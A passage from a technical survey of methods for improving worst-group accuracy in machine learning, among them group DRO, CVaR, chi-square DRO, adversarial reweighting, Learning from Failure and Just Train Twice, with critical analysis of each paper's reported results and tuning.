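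*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses the geometry of the max-margin classifier to explain why discarding data can help, although ordinary learning theory suggests it should hurt because more classifiers fit a smaller dataset. The max-margin boundary lies midway between the outermost examples of the two classes. If the distribution has tails, a larger sample has more extreme outermost examples. Reweighting cannot move the boundary because it leaves the examples in place, but discarding can because it removes some of the extreme ones.

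In an example with one feature, the majority class is normally distributed around $-4$ and the minority class around $4$, both with standard deviation 1. The best boundary for the worse-off class is 0. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.85, and the largest of 100 about 2.5. With 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, the closest points of the two classes are therefore near $-0.15$ and $1.5$, and the boundary falls halfway between them, near 0.67, on the minority's side. The minority's error is about 0.04%, against 0.003% with the boundary at 0. Cutting the majority to 100 examples brings the boundary back to 0 on average, with some scatter from the small sample. The errors are tiny because the analysis assumes the classes are separable.

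The effect depends on the tails of the feature distribution. A uniform distribution has a hard edge, so the most extreme of 100 examples lies nearly as far out as the most extreme of 10,000. The boundary therefore hardly moves, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling has no advantage in this case and can do worse. When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the same mechanism tilts the boundary. The max-margin classifier converges to one that relies on the spurious feature if the tails are normal and spread far enough compared with that feature's strength, and to one that ignores it if the features are uniform.

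They tested the idea on real data by training a ResNet-50 on average loss, then refitting its final layer on a group-balanced subsample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA, where average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. Using only the four strongest directions in the network's features gave almost the same gains, and plots of those directions looked more like distributions with tails than like uniform ones. The comparison did not include reweighting, though, so it shows that balancing helps but not whether discarding data helps more than weighting would have. With only four features, the model may well not fit all the training data, in which case weighting could have worked too.

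Discarding examples leaves less data to train on, and *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) derives both the benefits and the drawbacks for max-margin classifiers. Equalizing the classes is enough to correct a shifted boundary, but correcting one tilted by a spurious feature requires group labels. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open what a developer can achieve without those labels, which is the situation the chi-square bound was meant for.

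## Tests of fairness without demographic labels

Hashimoto and colleagues designed chi-square DRO for services that learn from their own users, such as speech recognizers and keyboards. If a model serves a minority group badly, some of its members leave. The group then supplies less of the data for the next model, which serves the remaining members worse. The paper tested whether the method breaks this loop, first in a simulation and then in a user study. Later papers looked for neglected groups in other ways and tried their methods on census, court and school records.

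### The feedback loop

Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$. The next round has

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the group's loss, $\nu(R)$ is the fraction of users who stay at loss $R$, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The function $\nu$ falls as the loss rises. Each group's share of the next training set equals its share of the users.

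Under average-loss training, two groups that start out equal can drift apart by chance. In one of the paper's examples, one group is at $-1$ and the other at $+1$, the model is a single number $\theta$, the loss is the squared distance from $\theta$, and a group with loss $R$ keeps a fraction $e^{-R}$ of its users. When both groups have size $\lambda$, training sets $\theta$ to 0 and every user has a loss of 1. Suppose that, by chance, the group at $+1$ then grows to $\lambda+\varepsilon$ users and the other shrinks to $\lambda-\varepsilon$.

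1. The average-loss model moves to the mean of the data, $\theta=\varepsilon/\lambda$.
2. The larger group's loss falls to about $1-2\varepsilon/\lambda$, and the smaller group's rises to about $1+2\varepsilon/\lambda$.
3. The larger group keeps about $(\lambda+\varepsilon)\,e^{-1}(1+2\varepsilon/\lambda)\approx e^{-1}(\lambda+3\varepsilon)$ users.
4. Both groups gain the same number of newcomers, so the lead grows from $\varepsilon$ to $3\varepsilon/e\approx 1.10\,\varepsilon$.

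The lead therefore grows by about 10% a round at first, and the model ends up at the mean of one group. The result depends on how users react. If a fraction $e^{-2R}$ stay, the same calculation gives a factor of $5/e^2\approx 0.68$. The lead then shrinks because most users leave every round and newcomers make up most of the data.

### The simulation

Hashimoto and colleagues simulate two groups of users, each a Gaussian cluster of points in a plane, and refit a logistic regression every round to classify them. Each round, 1,000 new users join each group, and users leave at a rate equal to their group's error rate. One linear rule classifies both groups accurately, but the best rule for one group alone is right only half the time on the other.

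Average-loss training served both groups well at first. Random fluctuations then put one group ahead, and in most runs the other group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. Chi-square DRO kept accuracy at about 80%. Its threshold was set on the assumption that the smallest group would hold at least 20% of the data, but accuracy was still 75% for a minority of 1%.

Two features of the setup favor DRO. One rule works for both groups, so protecting the minority does the majority little harm. Hashimoto and colleagues also fix the length of the weight vector at 1. Without this constraint, DRO could have settled on a model with all its weights at zero, which predicts nothing. Such a model puts every case on the decision boundary, where the loss is below DRO's threshold, so its DRO objective would be exactly zero.

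### The autocomplete study

For the user study, Hashimoto and colleagues trained bigram models, which predict each word from only the previous word, on 366,361 tweets that earlier research had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. African-American English made up 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90% of the tweets. For each mix, they trained one model to minimize average loss and one with DRO, producing ten autocomplete systems.

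The study collected 1,000 responses on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, with 50 workers for each combination of system and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect on an on-screen keyboard while the system suggested words. The study assigned dialects without regard to the workers' own speech, so a "minority user" is anyone who received African-American English tweets. The retention rate is the share of workers who said they would use the suggestions for their own writing. Satisfaction is a rating from 1 to 5 of how happy workers were with the whole task. Workers also rated the suggestions themselves, but the paper uses those ratings only to screen out careless responses.

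The study measured these answers but simulated the later rounds. Workers did not return for a second round, and the study did not train a model on what they typed. Hashimoto and colleagues fitted monotone curves to the answers at the five mixes and put the curves into the equation above. In the simulation, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while the majority's satisfaction and retention fell slightly.

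With 50 workers, a retention rate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a 15-point gap between two such cells is less than two standard errors of the difference. Fitting one curve through five mixes reduces the noise, but the paper's error bars cover only the middle half of the resampled estimates. A benefit is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Under DRO the minority was more satisfied than the majority. Workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss did not quite match users' satisfaction. The paper warns against high-stakes uses such as loans for a similar reason, since the high-loss cases that DRO selects may not be the people harmed by past discrimination.

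### Adversarially reweighted learning

High loss can also come from noise. To avoid focusing training on noisy examples, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, assume that the inputs and labels contain information about who belongs to a neglected group, as a postal code can indicate race. They call a group computationally identifiable if some function in a chosen family can pick out its members from the input $x$ and the label $y$ alone.

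Their method trains two networks in alternation. The learner does the classification task. The adversary reads $x$ and $y$ and outputs a number $f_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example, which sets the example's weight:

$$w_i=1+n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

The learner minimizes the weighted loss and the adversary maximizes it. With $p_i=f_i/\sum_j f_j$, the objective divided by $n$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i=\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i+\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i,$$

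which is the ordinary average loss plus a second average that the adversary controls. No example ever drops out, unlike in CVaR. The adversary also cannot put weight on arbitrary high-loss examples, since the weights must come from a function of the features and the label. A linear adversary worked best on the datasets in the paper, and it has too few parameters to single out scattered mislabeled cases.

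Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with groups defined by race and sex. Adult has 40,701 census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. LSAC covers 27,479 law students, and the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam. COMPAS covers 7,215 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will be arrested again within two years. The researchers removed race and sex from the inputs and used them only to measure results. Their metric was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table shows the AUC of the worst-served group, averaged over 10 runs.

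| Training method | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| Chi-square DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| Group balancing by group and class (needs group labels) | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.678 |

Compared with training on average loss, adversarial reweighting gained 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC but lost 1.6 on COMPAS. The gain was larger for Black women, the smallest group on Adult, whose score rose from 0.875 to 0.942. The tuned DRO model reached 0.933 on that group, and group balancing reached 0.932. Under both adversarial reweighting and DRO, the worst-served group on Adult was white men, the dataset's largest group.

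DRO's results on LSAC look too poor to be a fair test of the objective. When the threshold is zero, every example counts and the objective is the average squared loss, which should rank cases reasonably well. Yet even when tuned for overall AUC, DRO scored about 10 points lower on that measure than average-loss training, which suggests a problem with tuning or optimization.

Some of the gain from adversarial reweighting probably comes from class balancing. Only 23% of the Adult records are in the high-income class, and the adversary gave high weights to all of them, including those the learner already classified correctly. When the adversary received only race and sex as inputs, the AUC for Black women rose from 0.875 to 0.879, and adding the label to those inputs raised it to 0.907. Lahoti and colleagues also tried fixed weights based on the groups, but they did not test plain class balancing,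 so it is unknown how much of the gain class balancing explains.

"Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning" attributes the failure on COMPAS to groups that are hard to identify and labels that are noisy. A linear model predicted race from $x$ and $y$ with an accuracy of 0.90 on Adult, 0.94 on LSAC and 0.61 on COMPAS. Always guessing the more common race would score nearly as well on Adult and COMPAS, because about 90% of the white and Black people in Adult are white and about 60% of those in COMPAS are Black. The accuracy for sex on Adult was 0.84, well above the two thirds that always guessing "male" would achieve. The adversary could therefore find women in Adult, but the figures do not show that it could find racial groups in Adult or COMPAS. The data may still contain a weaker signal of race that accuracy does not reveal. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and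 its meta-review (2020) called a clear explanation of the COMPAS result critically important.

The evidence on label noise is clearer. Lahoti and colleagues flipped the labels of a random fraction of the Adult training examples and set DRO to protect any group of at least 20% of the data. Adversarial reweighting and DRO did about equally well until the flipped fraction passed 20%, when the wrong labels alone could fill the high-loss tail. DRO's performance then fell sharply. Adversarial reweighting also got worse with noise, but less steeply.

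### When only the size of the group is known

In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) study "$\alpha$-sized worst-case fairness." The developer knows only the smallest group's share, $\alpha$, and tries to do as well as possible on the worst-performing subset of that size. With loss as the measure, this is the CVaR objective.

Li and colleagues suggest a way to estimate a group's share $\alpha$ without learning anybody's group. Each person is asked whether they belong to the group and flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads a second flip decides the answer. If a fraction $\beta$ of people answer "yes", then $\beta=\tfrac14(1-\alpha)+\tfrac34\alpha$, so $\alpha=2\beta-\tfrac12$. The estimate is noisy for small groups. For the smallest group in Adult, with 4.78% of the records, a survey of 1,000 people would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points,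 and reducing it to half a point would take about 30,000 people. In their experiments, they computed $\alpha$ from the true group labels.

At each step, their method, intrinsic reweighting, averages the gradients of the highest-loss examples and compares this average with every example's own gradient. An example gets more weight the better its gradient aligns with the average, and none if the two point in opposing directions. An easy example can therefore get weight if learning from it would also reduce the loss on the highest-loss examples. A hard example gets no weight if its gradient is zero.

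Over 10 runs on Adult, worst-group accuracy was 69.7% for chi-square DRO, 69.9% for CVaR and 79.8% for intrinsic reweighting. A method that used the group labels in training reached 81.2%. Intrinsic reweighting also beat both tail objectives on Law School data, COMPAS and CelebA. The CelebA groups were combinations of gender and age, so the 91.1% it reached there does not measure accuracy on blond men.

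The tables have no average-loss baseline, so they cannot show whether intrinsic reweighting improves on ordinary training. The competing methods also look weak on Adult. Based on the class share that Lahoti and colleagues give, a model that always predicts low income would be right about 77% of the time, while DRO's overall accuracy was 76.3% and CVaR's was 75.1%. DRO had a lower average loss than another reweighting method in the comparison but also a lower accuracy.

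A model that hedges on every case can produce this pattern. If it gives each answer a probability of one half, every loss is 0.69, and so is CVaR at 5%. A model that is right on 95% of cases but gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.1 on the other 5% has a CVaR of 2.3 at the same level. The first model therefore has the better CVaR, although its guesses are no better than coin flips.

### Larger tests on tabular data

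*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) is a much larger comparison, covering 17 kinds of models, eight tabular datasets and more than 340,000 configurations. The datasets range from 1,000 credit records to 499,350 census records, and each has four groups defined by two attributes such as race and sex. The robust methods included CVaR, chi-square DRO and group DRO, all of which trained neural networks. The comparison also included tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and are a standard choice for tabular data. These were trained on average loss with no adjustment for groups.

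Tree ensembles matched or beat the robust methods on worst-group accuracy. Two other methods each scored higher on one dataset, but neither difference was statistically significant. On three of the four largest datasets, a tree ensemble called XGBoost did significantly better than chi-square DRO and group DRO on both overall and worst-group accuracy, even though group DRO uses group labels. XGBoost also needed much less compute. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 configurations of chi-square DRO took 58 GPU-days.

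The tree ensembles differ from the networks in both architecture and training objective, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The usual algorithms for tree ensembles cannot train on these robust losses, which require a model with gradients. Gardner and colleagues therefore leave open whether tail training improves a given network. They do show that a developer with tabular data could get equal or better worst-group accuracy by switching to a tree ensemble and keeping the average loss.

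They also found that a low CVaR was a poor guide for choosing among robust models. Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and methods. When the researchers chose the model with the lowest CVaR instead of the most accurate one, models trained with chi-square DRO or group DRO lost a significant amount of worst-group accuracy. XGBoost's worst-group accuracy was nearly the same under either selection rule.

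A developer can tune on overall accuracy without group labels, but cannot learn from it how the worst group fares. Hashimoto and colleagues, Lahoti and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Gardner and colleagues all used group labels to report their results. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that in a real application without demographic data, it is hard to tell whether a method like theirs has helped.

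## The upweighting methods and the results their authors reported

Most of the evidence on tail training in deep networks comes from four methods that give extra weight to cases a model gets wrong. The methods differ in how they find those cases. Group DRO uses group labels, and CVaR DRO uses the highest losses in each batch of training data. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice (JTT) use the mistakes of a separate model.

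### Group DRO

To train on the group DRO objective in small steps, Sagawa and colleagues write it with a weight $q_g$ for each of the $m$ groups:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,L_g(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_g\ge 0,\ \ \sum_g q_g=1,$$

where $L_g$ is the mean loss of group $g$. The algorithm doesn't put all the weight on the worst group at once but moves it there gradually:

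1. Start with equal weights, $q_g=1/m$.
2. Pick a group at random, each with the same chance, and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, scaled by the group's weight.
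6. Return to step 2.

Suppose two groups have steady losses of 2.0 and 0.1, and the step size is 0.01, the default. After 100 draws from each group, the ratio of their weights is $e^{0.01\times 100\times 1.9}\approx 6.7$, so the worse group has 87% of the weight. If the model improves on that group, the group's weight grows more slowly and the other group can catch up. With a step size of zero, the weights never change and the method is the same as group balancing.

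Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which emphasized the group with the highest average loss at every step, was unstable in some settings. Their version adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. For convex losses, they prove that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. It needs a group label on every training example because steps 2 and 3 depend on the group.

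### Strong regularization and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues first trained their networks to convergence with standard settings. Both average-loss training and group DRO fitted at least 99% of the worst group's training examples, which left little for either objective to improve. They then tried two ways to keep the models from fitting every training example. One was a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large parameters. They raised its coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was to stop training early, after one pass through the images instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA, and after three passes through MultiNLI instead of 20.

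| Worst-group test accuracy | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

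On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO helped only when something kept the model from fitting the training data. On Waterbirds it gained 17 points even with standard settings, although Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO without regularization as no better than average-loss training. Perhaps 300 passes through the training data were too few to reach the limit that the reweighting theorems describe.

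On the image datasets, the regularization that helped group DRO made average-loss training worse, which inflates the gaps in the table. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the average-loss model got 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, while group DRO got 97.5%. A fairer baseline for group DRO's 84.6% worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds is the 60.0% that average-loss training reached with standard settings, which makes the gain about 25 points instead of 63.

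Even with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. At $C=2$, the value that did best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the small group has the highest adjusted loss until its training loss is well below the others'. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about three points.

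### Group DRO against group balancing

In a final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned average-loss training, group balancing and group DRO over the same grid of penalties and stopping points, and used validation data to choose the best model for each method. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Average loss | Group balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
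| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

Group balancing achieved nearly nine tenths of group DRO's gain on the two image datasets. Group DRO's remaining lead was 3.4 points on Waterbirds, about two standard errors of the difference, and 5.6 points on CelebA, about one and a half. Group DRO also had the size adjustment, and group balancing did not. That adjustment added 5.9 points on Waterbirds in the earlier experiment, more than the remaining gap there, so the gap may have little to do with group DRO's changing weights. MultiNLI is better evidence that the changing weights help, because group DRO gained 11 points there and group balancing gained nothing. Sagawa and colleagues think that balancing overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

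They also give a theoretical explanation of why fixed weights can fail to match group DRO. For convex losses, there is always a fixed weighting of the data whose minimizers include the group DRO solution, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such a weighting may not exist. In their example with two data points, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

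Group DRO tolerates some error in the choice of groups. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, for a total of 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% when it minimized average loss. Lipstick is a close proxy for gender in these photographs, so the result is better evidence about mislabeled attributes than about unknown ones.

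### CVaR on minibatches

CVaR needs no group labels, but finding the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training set requires the loss on every example, which is too expensive to compute at every step. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyze the obvious shortcut of looking for the tail within each batch:

1. Draw $n$ training examples at random and compute their losses.
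2. Give the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses a weight of $1/(\alpha n)$ each, and the others zero.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.
4. Draw a new batch.

If $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the example with the next-highest loss gets the remaining weight. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a batch of 64, the 12 examples with the highest losses get 7.8% of the weight each and the thirteenth gets 6.3%.

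The shortcut underestimates the true CVaR on average. Suppose 1% of cases have a loss of 1, the rest have a loss of 0, and $\alpha$ is 1%. The true CVaR is 1. A batch of 100 has a CVaR of 1 if it contains a case with a loss of 1, and 0 otherwise. About 63% of batches contain one, so the average is 0.63. The average is 0.10 for batches of 10 and 0.88 for batches of 1,000. Levy and colleagues prove that for batches of $n$ examples, the gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ times the largest possible loss. Since $\alpha n$ is the expected number of tail examples in a batch, the bound is useful only if a typical batch contains many of them.

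They tested the shortcut by training linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. One task mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. With most batch sizes above 10, training came close to the best value of the objective, much closer than the bound guarantees. Batches of 50 to 5,000 needed 9 to 36 times less computation than using the whole dataset at every step.

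Levy and colleagues' gains on the hard cases were mostly in loss. Across CVaR and two chi-square objectives, the loss on the worst subgroup of digits was 17.5% to 27% lower than with average-loss training, but accuracy improved only slightly. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, accuracy rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1. They conclude that robust training helps mainly when the measure is continuous, like the loss, and less when it counts right and wrong answers. That fits the proofs for the 0–1 loss and suggests that robust training may not improve worst-group accuracy much.

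### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, start from the observation that a misleading correlation in the training data hurts a network only if the misleading feature is easier to learn than the genuine one. They colored handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had that digit's assigned color. A network trained on these images to recognize the digits scored 50.3% on test images where color and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When the task was to recognize the color instead, the correlation did no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%.

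In the harmful case, the loss on images that fit the correlation falls quickly. The loss on the exceptions rises at first and falls only when the other loss is close to zero. A network's early mistakes therefore show which examples go against the correlation. The method trains two networks side by side, one to make these mistakes and one to learn from them:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Update the first, "biased" network on a loss that favors examples it already gets right. With $p$ as its probability for the correct answer, this generalized cross-entropy is $(1-p^{q})/q$.
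3. Compute a weight for each example from the ordinary cross-entropy losses of the biased network, $\ell_B$, and the second network, $\ell_D$:

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}.$$

4. Update the second network on its cross-entropy loss multiplied by $W$.
5. Draw a new batch.

The gradient of the generalized loss is the ordinary gradient times $p^q$. With $q=0.7$, the value Nam and colleagues used, an example with $p=0.9$ keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient and one with $p=0.1$ keeps 20%. The biased network therefore learns to rely on the easy feature. An exception to the correlation might have a loss of 3.0 under the biased network and 1.0 under the second, which gives it a weight of 0.75. A typical example with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.09. Nam and colleagues use a moving average of the losses to stabilize training.

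The method depends on training the biased network with generalized cross-entropy. Training it with ordinary cross-entropy instead gave 49.9% accuracy on the colored digits, no better than average-loss training, while the full method reached 74.0%. The original purpose of generalized cross-entropy was to keep networks from learning wrong labels. The second network concentrates on the examples the first fails to learn, so a mislabeled example can get a high weight just as an exception does.

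Learning from Failure needs no group labels for training, but it assumes that the misleading feature is easier to learn than the intended one. On CelebA, Nam and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 84.2% over the four groups, weighted equally, against 70.3% for average-loss training and 85.4% for group DRO. The method averaged 81.2% on blond men and non-blond women, the two groups that go against the correlation. These figures are averages, so accuracy on the worst group could be well below them. If one of those two groups were at 95%, the other would be at about 67%.

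### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues drop the special loss and train the two models one after the other:

1. Train a first model on average loss for $T$ epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on average loss on the new set, and use only this model.

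The first run has to be short or strongly regularized, because a model that fits every training example leaves the error set empty. Liu and colleagues chose $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$ for Waterbirds, $T=1$ and $\lambda=50$ for CelebA, and $T=2$ and $\lambda=6$ for both language datasets.

The thousand invented cases from the first section show how JTT differs from CVaR. The 10 minority cases have a loss of 2.0 and the 20 hard majority cases a loss of 3.0. If there are two classes, losses this high mean the model gets all 30 wrong, so they form the error set. With $\lambda=50$, the new training set has $30\times 50+970=2{,}470$ entries. The minority cases have 20% of the weight, compared with 1% under average loss and none under CVaR at 1%. The hard majority cases have 40%. Like CVaR, JTT does not distinguish between the two kinds of error, but it upweights both. The easy cases stay in training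 with 39% of the weight. CVaR recomputes its tail at every step, whereas JTT's error set stays fixed throughout the second run.

JTT uses no group labels on the training data, but Liu and colleagues used such labels on a smaller validation set to choose $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings. They chose the settings for average-loss training, CVaR and Learning from Failure the same way.

### Results on the four datasets

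Liu and colleagues compared the methods on all four standard datasets, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. The last row is the mean of the four worst-group accuracies. Only group DRO uses group labels on the training data.

| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
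| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 91.2 / 78.0 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 80.8 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |
| Mean, worst group | 61.3 | 67.2 | 71.1 | 77.4 | 82.0 |

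JTT had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods without training group labels on every dataset. Liu and colleagues' headline result is that it closes 75% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO. For one dataset, the share is

$$\frac{\text{JTT}-\text{average loss}}{\text{group DRO}-\text{average loss}}.$$

JTT closes 75% of the gap on Waterbirds ($14.1/18.8$), 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. The mean of these four shares is 75%, while dividing JTT's mean gain of 16.2 points by the mean gap of 20.7 gives 78%. The share is smallest on MultiNLI, whose classes are nearly equal in size.

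The 95% on CivilComments is the least informative of the four. Liu and colleagues trained group DRO on the four-group version of the data but measured it on the 16 groups, and they left out the size adjustment that had helped on other datasets. They also note that simple class balancing does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments. Only about 11% of the comments in the four-group version are toxic, and JTT's error set consisted largely of toxic comments, so its upweighting may have worked mostly as class balancing. The table does not include class balancing for any dataset. Without CivilComments, the mean share is 68%.

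The gains in worst-group accuracy came with losses in average accuracy. JTT lost 4.0 points on Waterbirds, 7.6 on CelebA, 3.8 on MultiNLI and 1.5 on CivilComments, a mean of 4.2. On CelebA, its average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%, nearly tripling its errors. Compared with average-loss training, JTT correctly classified about 61 more of the 180 blond men in the test set but misclassified about 1,500 more of the 19,962 test photographs overall. Group DRO got a better worst-group result on CelebA and lost only 2.7 points of average accuracy, which suggests that JTT's extra errors came from upweighting the wrong photographs, not from an unavoidable trade-off.

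CVaR lost the most average accuracy on CelebA, 13.1 points, and batch size may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.00852, the share of blond men, and used batches of 128, so $\alpha n$ was about 1.09. The photograph with the highest loss then gets 92% of the weight in a batch, and the next one gets the rest. About a third of such batches contain no blond men, and the step then trains mostly on the highest-loss photograph from another group.

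### When the authors tune the rivals

The figures in the table depend on how thoroughly Liu and colleagues tuned each method. They selected every model they trained by worst-group accuracy on the same validation data, but they searched more settings for some methods than for others. On MultiNLI, they could choose from 24 combinations for JTT (three values of $\lambda$, two of $T$ and two optimizers for each of the two models). For CVaR, they had three values of $\alpha$ and, apparently, the same two optimizers, which makes six combinations.

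Those three values of $\alpha$ were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Liu and colleagues also tried the smallest group's share, but only on CelebA. On the other three datasets that share is about 1%, so they did not test a tail small enough for the guarantee on the worst group's loss to hold. A smaller $\alpha$ would probably not have helped, because 0.2 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on both language datasets did better on the validation data than the smaller values tested. On the language datasets it could hardly have mattered, because a batch tail must contain at least one example, which is 3% of a batch of 32 on MultiNLI and 6% of a batch of 16 on CivilComments.

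The tuning of Learning from Failure on CivilComments was fair in form, but the search ended at $q=0.00001$, which turns off the method's main component. At that value, generalized cross-entropy is practically the same as ordinary cross-entropy, so the first network is no longer deliberately biased. Nam and colleagues had found that this version gained almost nothing on their colored digits, and on CivilComments it gained 1.4 points over average-loss training.

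The same problem appears when Nam and colleagues run the competing method. On most of their artificial datasets, Learning from Failure beat group DRO, even though group DRO had the group labels. For example, when 99.5% of the colored digits fit the correlation, accuracy over all digit and color combinations was 63.4% for Learning from Failure and 59.7% for group DRO. They report fixed training runs of 50 to 200 epochs and mention no strong penalty, so they may have trained group DRO under the conditions in which Sagawa and colleagues found that it often does little. The measure may also explain part of the difference, since group DRO is designed to improve results for the worst group, not the average over groups.

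Baseline results also vary between papers. Average-loss training on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for Sagawa and colleagues and 72.6% for Liu and colleagues, though both teams tuned for that measure. The 8.9-point difference is nearly three times CVaR's gain over average loss in the JTT table. With the lower baseline, JTT would have closed 83% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO on Waterbirds, instead of 75%. Liu and colleagues took group DRO's figures for three datasets from the earlier paper, so the average-loss and group DRO results also come from different training runs.

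A method paper can therefore establish the accuracy its method reaches under stated conditions, such as JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds without training group labels. Its figures for rival methods are lower bounds, since better tuning could raise them. The ranking is most reliable where the gap is much larger than the differences that tuning produces, as with JTT's 33.9-point gain over average loss on CelebA. Even that gain is measured against training on unbalanced data, since only 15% of the photographs in CelebA show blond hair. Independent researchers later reran the comparisons with balanced baselines that they had tuned as carefully as the new methods.

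## Which examples the tail methods upweight

JTT and CVaR DRO both rely on mistakes and high losses to identify neglected groups. Liu and colleagues tested this by looking up the true groups of the training examples each method upweighted.

### What the error set contains

JTT's error set $E$ consists of the training examples that its first model misclassifies. Recall is the share of a group's examples that are in the set, and precision is the share of the set that belongs to the group. Enrichment is precision divided by the group's share of the training data. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples,

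$$\text{enrichment}=\frac{|E\cap g|\,/\,|E|}{n_g/n}=\frac{\text{recall}}{|E|/n}.$$

A randomly drawn set has an enrichment of about 1. In the table, the worst group is the group where the average-loss model had the lowest test accuracy. The last column is calculated from recall and enrichment.

| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Group's share of data | Enrichment | Error set's share of data |
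|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
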